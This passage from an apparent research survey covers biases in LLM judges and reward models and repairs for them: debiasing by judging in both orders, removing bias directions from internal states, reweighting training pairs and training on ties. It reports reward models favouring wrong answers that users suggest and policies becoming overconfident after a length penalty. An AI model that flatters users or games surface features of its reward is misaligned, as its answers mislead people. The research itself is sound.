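| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| | LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |

The combined method produced the clearest gains on MT-Bench, raising agreement with human voters by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash. But it also made Claude favour markdown and longer answers slightly more. A judge can therefore agree more with people without becoming less biased. The human voters may share some of those preferences.

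Judging in both orders raised agreement slightly for every judge on MT-Bench and lowered it for every judge on LLMBar. Much of this comes from counting a disagreement between the two orders as a tie. A tie is the right verdict for about a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs but never for an LLMBar pair, so on LLMBar the judge loses a point whenever the two orders disagree.

Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders keeps information that is lost when conflicting verdicts are declared a tie. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Soumik's rule declares a tie because the verdicts conflict, but the average of 65% still favours that answer. Averaging requires a judge that returns probabilities that can be checked against outcomes, as typed decision models are built to do.

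### Typed decision models

Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer in a single step. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Perplexity Decider, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with a decision layer in place of its text output. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues found that ordinary current judges cost 37 times as much as a typical typed model and took six times as long.

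They compared eight typed models with seven ordinary judges on nine biases. They measured the excess, which is the number of verdicts per 100 that change when a cue appears, minus the number that change when the same prompt is run again. The table shows the excess for the main cues, with ranges for the newer judges and the typed models.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges | Eight typed models |
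|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
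| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |

Among ordinary judges, the effects of order, claimed majorities and famous names have shrunk since GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the effect of emotional tone has not. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and citations, while the newer judges penalise them.

A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends on which answer contains the cue. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and fell to 31% when the better answer had one. The judges may be partly right to penalize these citations, since one is an implausible quotation from Nelson Mandela in an answer about young birds leaving the nest. But on a benchmark that puts such cues only on worse answers, this reaction would look like skill. Because of the reversal, a length correction fitted to an older judge could also increase a newer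 judge's bias.

The typed models are more sensitive to order, and some are more sensitive to claimed majorities and famous names. Claimed majorities changed 6 verdicts per 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for two typed models built on it. The experiment can't show whether fine-tuning, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation is responsible.

The usual instruction to ignore answer order did not remove position bias in the typed models. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes it by construction, but requires running each comparison twice. This averaging changed the typed models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Asking a separate question about each of the six criteria and averaging the results lowered the average excess for one model from 11.8 to 7.7 but raised it for others.

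### Ambiguous and clear tasks

Soumik's results come closest to showing whether a correction helps more on ambiguous tasks. Judging in both orders helped slightly on MT-Bench, where the answers were often close, and did harm on LLMBar, where one was clearly better. Reasoning helped four of the five judges more on LLMBar than on MT-Bench. The two benchmarks differ in how close the answers are, but neither comparison varied how much the judge knew about the user or the criteria.

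Soumik also broke down the preference for markdown by topic, but didn't test any correction by topic. Claude's score was 1.00 on factual questions and 0.00 on creative writing, and Gemini Pro's was 0.90 and 0.25. This is the reverse of what we might expect from a bias that grows as context thins, since creative prompts usually leave more open. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because headers and lists suit factual answers better than stories, but there are no human votes by topic to show how much. Each score also rests on only 20 verdicts.

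Another approach is to pass uncertain verdicts to a second judge. Lukassen and colleagues suggest using a typed model's own probability to identify them. This should help most where the first judge has little information, but it would miss the confident verdicts that an emotional tone or a citation reverses. The second judge may also make the same mistake. When a cue reversed a typed model's verdict, it reversed a current judge's verdict on the same prompt 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the typed model's verdict did not change.

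The leaderboard regressions could address the question more directly. AlpacaEval estimates one length weight for each model across all its prompts. Researchers could let the weight depend on the prompt:

length term = (φ + δ × v) × length difference

Here v is 1 for a vague prompt and 0 for a detailed one. A positive δ would suggest that the bias is stronger for vague prompts, but it might also reflect real quality, because a longer answer to a vague question can cover the needs of more possible users. Fitting the formula to padded and unpadded versions of the same answers would largely rule out that explanation.

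## Correcting reward models

A leaderboard can adjust a judge's verdicts afterwards, but a reward model's scores are used directly in training, so the policy learns from any bias left in them. Recent reward models still have several biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three Skywork-V2 models (including the leader of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard), one model from AllenAI, and an older model based on DeBERTa.

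### Biases that remain in strong reward models

The length test used school mathematics problems, because a correct answer to one can be long or short. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues find that such efforts can overcorrect.

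To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Hedging the correct answer this way lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it.

To test for sycophancy, they took questions that each reward model got right and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time, and the top model on the leaderboard did so 31% of the time. DeBERTa had the highest rate, but it also chose the correct answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, so any change to the prompt may make this model less accurate. Changing the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions also shifted the results by 2% to 28%.

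A less familiar bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. A text can be easy to predict for every model because it is plain, or for one model because it resembles that model's own writing. To separate the two, Fein and colleagues compare each model with a panel of others. Let s_m(y | x) be the log-probability that language model m gives to answer y after prompt x, divided by the answer's length in bytes. (They use bytes because models split text into tokens differently.) Then

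Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

A positive Δs_m means the answer is unusually predictable to m. Style sensitivity is the rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward model's score, computed here over 4,800 answers and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

The average size of the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of some language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked answers. The measure doesn't hold quality fixed, so if a strong model wrote some of the answers, a reward model's rankings could correlate with that model's style partly because those answers are better.

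### Removing a direction from the internal state

Just before it gives a score, a reward model has turned the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that tracks the bias. For length, they take the average state for padded correct answers, subtract the average for the concise versions, and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. The repair then replaces h with

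h − α (p · h) p

Here p · h is how far the state lies along the direction, and α, usually 1, sets how much of that component to remove. If the final layer computes the score as w · h, the correction subtracts α (p · h)(w · p) from the score. This acts as a length penalty when the model rewards length and as a bonus when the model penalises it, so the same procedure can correct both DeBERTa and the newer models that have the opposite bias.

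The repair significantly narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. It also worked outside mathematics, reducing the correlation between length and DeBERTa's score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and position together lowered the five models' average accuracy on that benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss, which is generous, because about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

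In a test closer to real use, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new prompts. After correction, the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics. In mathematics, the share of picked answers that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. For general instructions, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a correction for length may need to be fitted to the kind of task.

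The right correction strength also differs between models. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and measured how well a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with whether it got the question right. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leaderboard leader, complete removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it at 0.35. The leader's preference for confident statements apparently carried information about whether the answer was right, and complete removal lost that information.

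Sycophancy has the same problem in a worse form. Agreeing with the user helps when the user is right, and Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without losing some of this useful agreement or causing other damage. They group sensitivity to model style with sycophancy, arguing that style is mixed up with content and that its effect varies with the prompt. Length, uncertainty and position biases were easier to correct because most of the unwanted effect lay along directions that could be removed from the models with little damage.

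### When one bias replaces another

Removing a bias from a reward model's scores can still make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Bias Substitution* how correcting for one surface feature can push a policy towards another. This can happen because surface features are correlated with one another and each carries a little information about quality.

Suppose that a reward model favours both long answers and confident ones, and that in the policy's ordinary writing the longer answers hedge more. Measure both features in standard deviations and let their correlation be −0.5. The score rises by 0.2 for each unit of length and 0.1 for each unit of confidence, and the drift penalty β is 0.1. If both features follow a normal distribution, the best possible policy shifts the average of each by

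shift = (the feature's own weight + correlation × the other feature's weight) / β

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence | +1.5 | 0 |
| Confidence only, after the repair | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The weight on confidence is 0.1 in both rows. Before the repair, the reward for length cancelled its effect by favouring long, hedging answers, but after the repair nothing cancels it. A developer who checked the repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers would find no weight on length and an unchanged weight on confidence, and so would have no reason to expect an overconfident policy.

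Lamparth and colleagues observed this tradeoff when they trained a small Llama model with a Skywork-V2 reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The penalty shortened answers, but the Llama model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

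The penalty was heavy, since a 4-point gap corresponds to a 98% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. To save words, a policy trained with such a penalty may drop its hedges and the reasoning that leads to correct answers. The harm would then come from brevity rather than a leftover reward for confidence.

The researchers count a repair as fully successful only if the true quality of the policy's answers rises and no other irrelevant surface feature shifts. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a full success from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers the policy learns to write. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with the evidence needed to certify a full success.

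They propose testing the repaired reward model on at least two starting policies, either by training them or by picking the best of many sampled answers. Developers would then report how length, confidence and sycophancy changed, along with correctness and the usual benchmark score. This would have exposed the overconfident trivia answers, but it can't reveal changes in features that nobody measures, such as more frequent mentions of goblins.

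### Changing the score, the model or the training data

The simplest of the other repairs, score calibration, corrects the reward model's output without changing the model. A method by Huang and colleagues estimates how scores vary with length over many answers and subtracts the trend, much as the leaderboard regressions do. In the best-of-64 test on general instructions, Fein and colleagues found that calibration did less than removing a direction to reduce the correlation between length and score and to raise the length-controlled win rate. A trend pooled over many prompts partly reflects that some prompts call for longer answers, whereas picking the best answer depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

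Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use a sparse autoencoder to split the reward model's internal state into separate features. They compare 500 pairs of answers that differ only in Markdown formatting to find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting, then set those features to zero whenever the model scores an answer. Most of the strongest candidate features were in the second to fourth layers of the network, and many respond to specific marks, such as the asterisks for bold type.

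Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, change how much each training pair counts. Their method samples many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model. If the copies that do worse on some training pair tend to do better on a benchmark, giving that pair less weight should help on the benchmark. The susceptibility of the benchmark loss to a pair expresses this as a covariance over the copies:

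susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the benchmark, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The researchers calculated new weights from the susceptibilities of about 74,500 pairs and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the winner and the loser.

Both teams used RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in easy comparisons, the same style in normal ones, and a less elaborate style in hard ones. The table shows accuracy before and after each repair.

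| Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six reward models | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 |
| Reweighting, one Gemma 2 model | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Most of the accuracy lost on easy comparisons should be lost in a successful repair, because a preference for elaborate answers leads the reward model to the right choice there for the wrong reason. With SteerRM, accuracy is still about 30 points higher on easy comparisons than on hard ones. Part of that gap may come from answer length, which RM-Bench also varies but SteerRM didn't target.

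Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method. They took the average difference between the internal states for Markdown and plain text, and subtracted it from the internal states of every answer, plain or formatted, at several layers. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, not far from chance. Fein and colleagues may have succeeded where this method failed because they removed only as much of the direction as each answer contained, and only at the last layer.

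Reweighting gains more on the hard comparisons, but Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from losses on RM-Bench itself, so part of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. After reweighting, accuracy on chat questions was 65.5% for easy comparisons and 65.9% for hard ones, but 74.3% when the styles matched. The model no longer favoured elaborate answers on average, but differences in style still seem to have caused mistakes in both directions.

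As a side effect, the reweighting also cut accuracy on the easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for requests about sensitive subjects that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which a fuller answer beats a short refusal. Correcting for length works against such pairs, so it can teach a reward model to favour refusals.

### Training on ties

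Most of these repairs start from a known bias or a benchmark that exposes one, but training on ties can in principle work without either. A tie is a pair of equally good answers to one prompt that differ on the surface. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add ties to the ordinary preference data and pick the winner of each at random. They mainly study direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, but the same mathematics applies to reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

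Random labels might seem to teach nothing. But let m be the gap between the scores of the two tied answers. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is

−½ × [ log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m) ]

When the label is equally likely to favour either answer, a model minimises its average loss by giving both the same score. Scoring the longer answer 2 points higher lowers the loss by 0.57 when the label favours that answer but raises it by 1.43 when it doesn't, so the average rises from 0.69 to 1.13. An ordinary pair is less demanding, because the winner only has to score higher than the loser, and a model can achieve that by relying on content, surface or both.

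The theory uses a simplified reward model in which the gap between two scores is a content weight times the difference in content, plus a surface weight times the difference in surface. Scale both differences so that their average square is 1. Let μ_c and μ_s be the preferred answers' average lead in content and surface, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. If the gaps in score stay small, training on ordinary pairs settles at

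surface weight = 2 × (μ_s − ρ μ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

The surface weight is zero only when μ_s equals ρ μ_c, where the surface feature adds no information about the winner beyond what the content provides. Labellers who pick the longer response when two are close in quality push μ_s above ρ μ_c, which makes the weight positive. More data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the same weight.

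Ties add surface differences with no average lead for either side and no difference in content. Suppose that μ_c is 0.30, μ_s is 0.25 and ρ is 0.5. Solving the same equations with ties included gives these weights:

| Training data | Surface weight | Content weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 30% ties, with surface differences of the usual size | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 30% ties, with squared surface differences five times as large | 0.07 | 0.57 |

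The content weight rises towards 0.60, its value if the surface feature did not exist, so ties do more than shrink every weight. Moya and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of this model, ties reduce the surface weight to at most α / (α + (1 − α)v) of its old value. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and v is the average squared surface difference in ties divided by that in ordinary pairs. For the two rows with ties, the limits are 0.70 and 0.32, and the actual fractions are 0.64 and 0.26.

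### Hotels and street numbers

To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained a small Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. The test sets kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it. When the training data included ties, they made up 30% of it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

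| Training data | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

In high-contrast ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In low-contrast ties, the details followed the tiny remaining difference in quality. Models trained with ties had more training data than the model trained without them, but there were equal numbers of both kinds of tie, so extra data can't explain the advantage of high contrast. In a separate series of runs, training data with 10% ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from data with 50% ties.

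In an experiment with a simple neural network and artificial data, accuracy with the link reversed stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up 25% of the pairs, accuracy reached about 70%.

Ties differ from the counterfactual training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, in which the answer with the added feature always loses. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, point out that nothing stops training on such one-sided pairs from pushing a feature's weight past zero, so the model can end up penalizing the feature. With balanced ties, the loss is lowest when the weight is zero, so training doesn't push it past that point. One-sided pairs reduce a bias faster per example, especially a slight one, but only for features that someone has already identified.

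### Choosing and finding ties

Some ties do much more than others. If a model already gives both answers the same score, training on the pair changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive the effect of adding a single tie to the training data:

reduction in surface reliance ∝ tanh(m / 2) × alignment

Here m is the trained model's score gap on the tie. Alignment measures whether correcting that gap also reduces the model's overall reliance on surface features. Calculating alignment for a large model takes a lot of compute, and it can have the opposite sign to m, in which case correcting the gap increases that reliance. But under a simple statistical model of the ties, a larger gap predicts better alignment. A rule that needs less compute is therefore to score every candidate tie with the biased model and keep those with the largest gaps, whichever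 answer scores higher.

The 500 ties chosen by this rule gave 92.1% accuracy on a version of the hotel task with the link reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In a second task, the safer of two answers was always the better one, but it usually had more copies of an emoji in training and fewer in the test. The selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy on this task, and the random ones gave 59.3%. The advantage disappears as the selection grows to include the whole pool.

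Developers would still need a supply of ties. Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators declare two answers equally good, and have the impression that some companies already collect such verdicts and then discard them. Developers could also ask a model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then have people or AI judges check the result. In both the theory and the experiments, near-ties also work, as long as the paired answers differ much more on the surface than in quality.

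Annotators could instead try to decide which of two nearly equal answers is better. Thornley and colleagues think this would be riskier, because surface features are most likely to sway that kind of judgement. If the winners tend to be the longer answers, the extra labels can strengthen the bias they were meant to remove.

A reader of their post objected that nobody can observe true quality. A developer may judge an answer both quickly and more carefully, and the errors in the two judgements are probably related. Thornley and colleagues agree that ties chosen by careful judgement can't improve a model beyond that judgement. If careful and quick annotators both overrate confident answers, for example, they won't recognise a confident answer and an equally good hedged one as a tie. Ties chosen carefully would still make the model rely less on whatever sways only the quick judgement.

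Thin context often produces ties, because a vague request may give no reason to prefer one answer over another. A model trained on tied pairs should learn not to change its score for length or layout alone. But none of these experiments used vague requests. In the hotel task, the prompt describes the user's needs, and the experimenters decided in advance that lobby size was irrelevant.

When a request is vague, an annotator may also declare a tie for two reasons. The answers may be equally good for everyone, like the two lists of Japanese etiquette norms. Or each may be better for some users, like the two essays about pineapple on pizza, and the annotator can't tell who is asking. Random labels suit the first kind of tie, but in the second they train the reward model to score the answers equally despite a difference that would matter if the user were known. Adding training examples that pair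 the same answers with a description of the user, and label the answer that description favors, could keep this from carrying over to more specific prompts.
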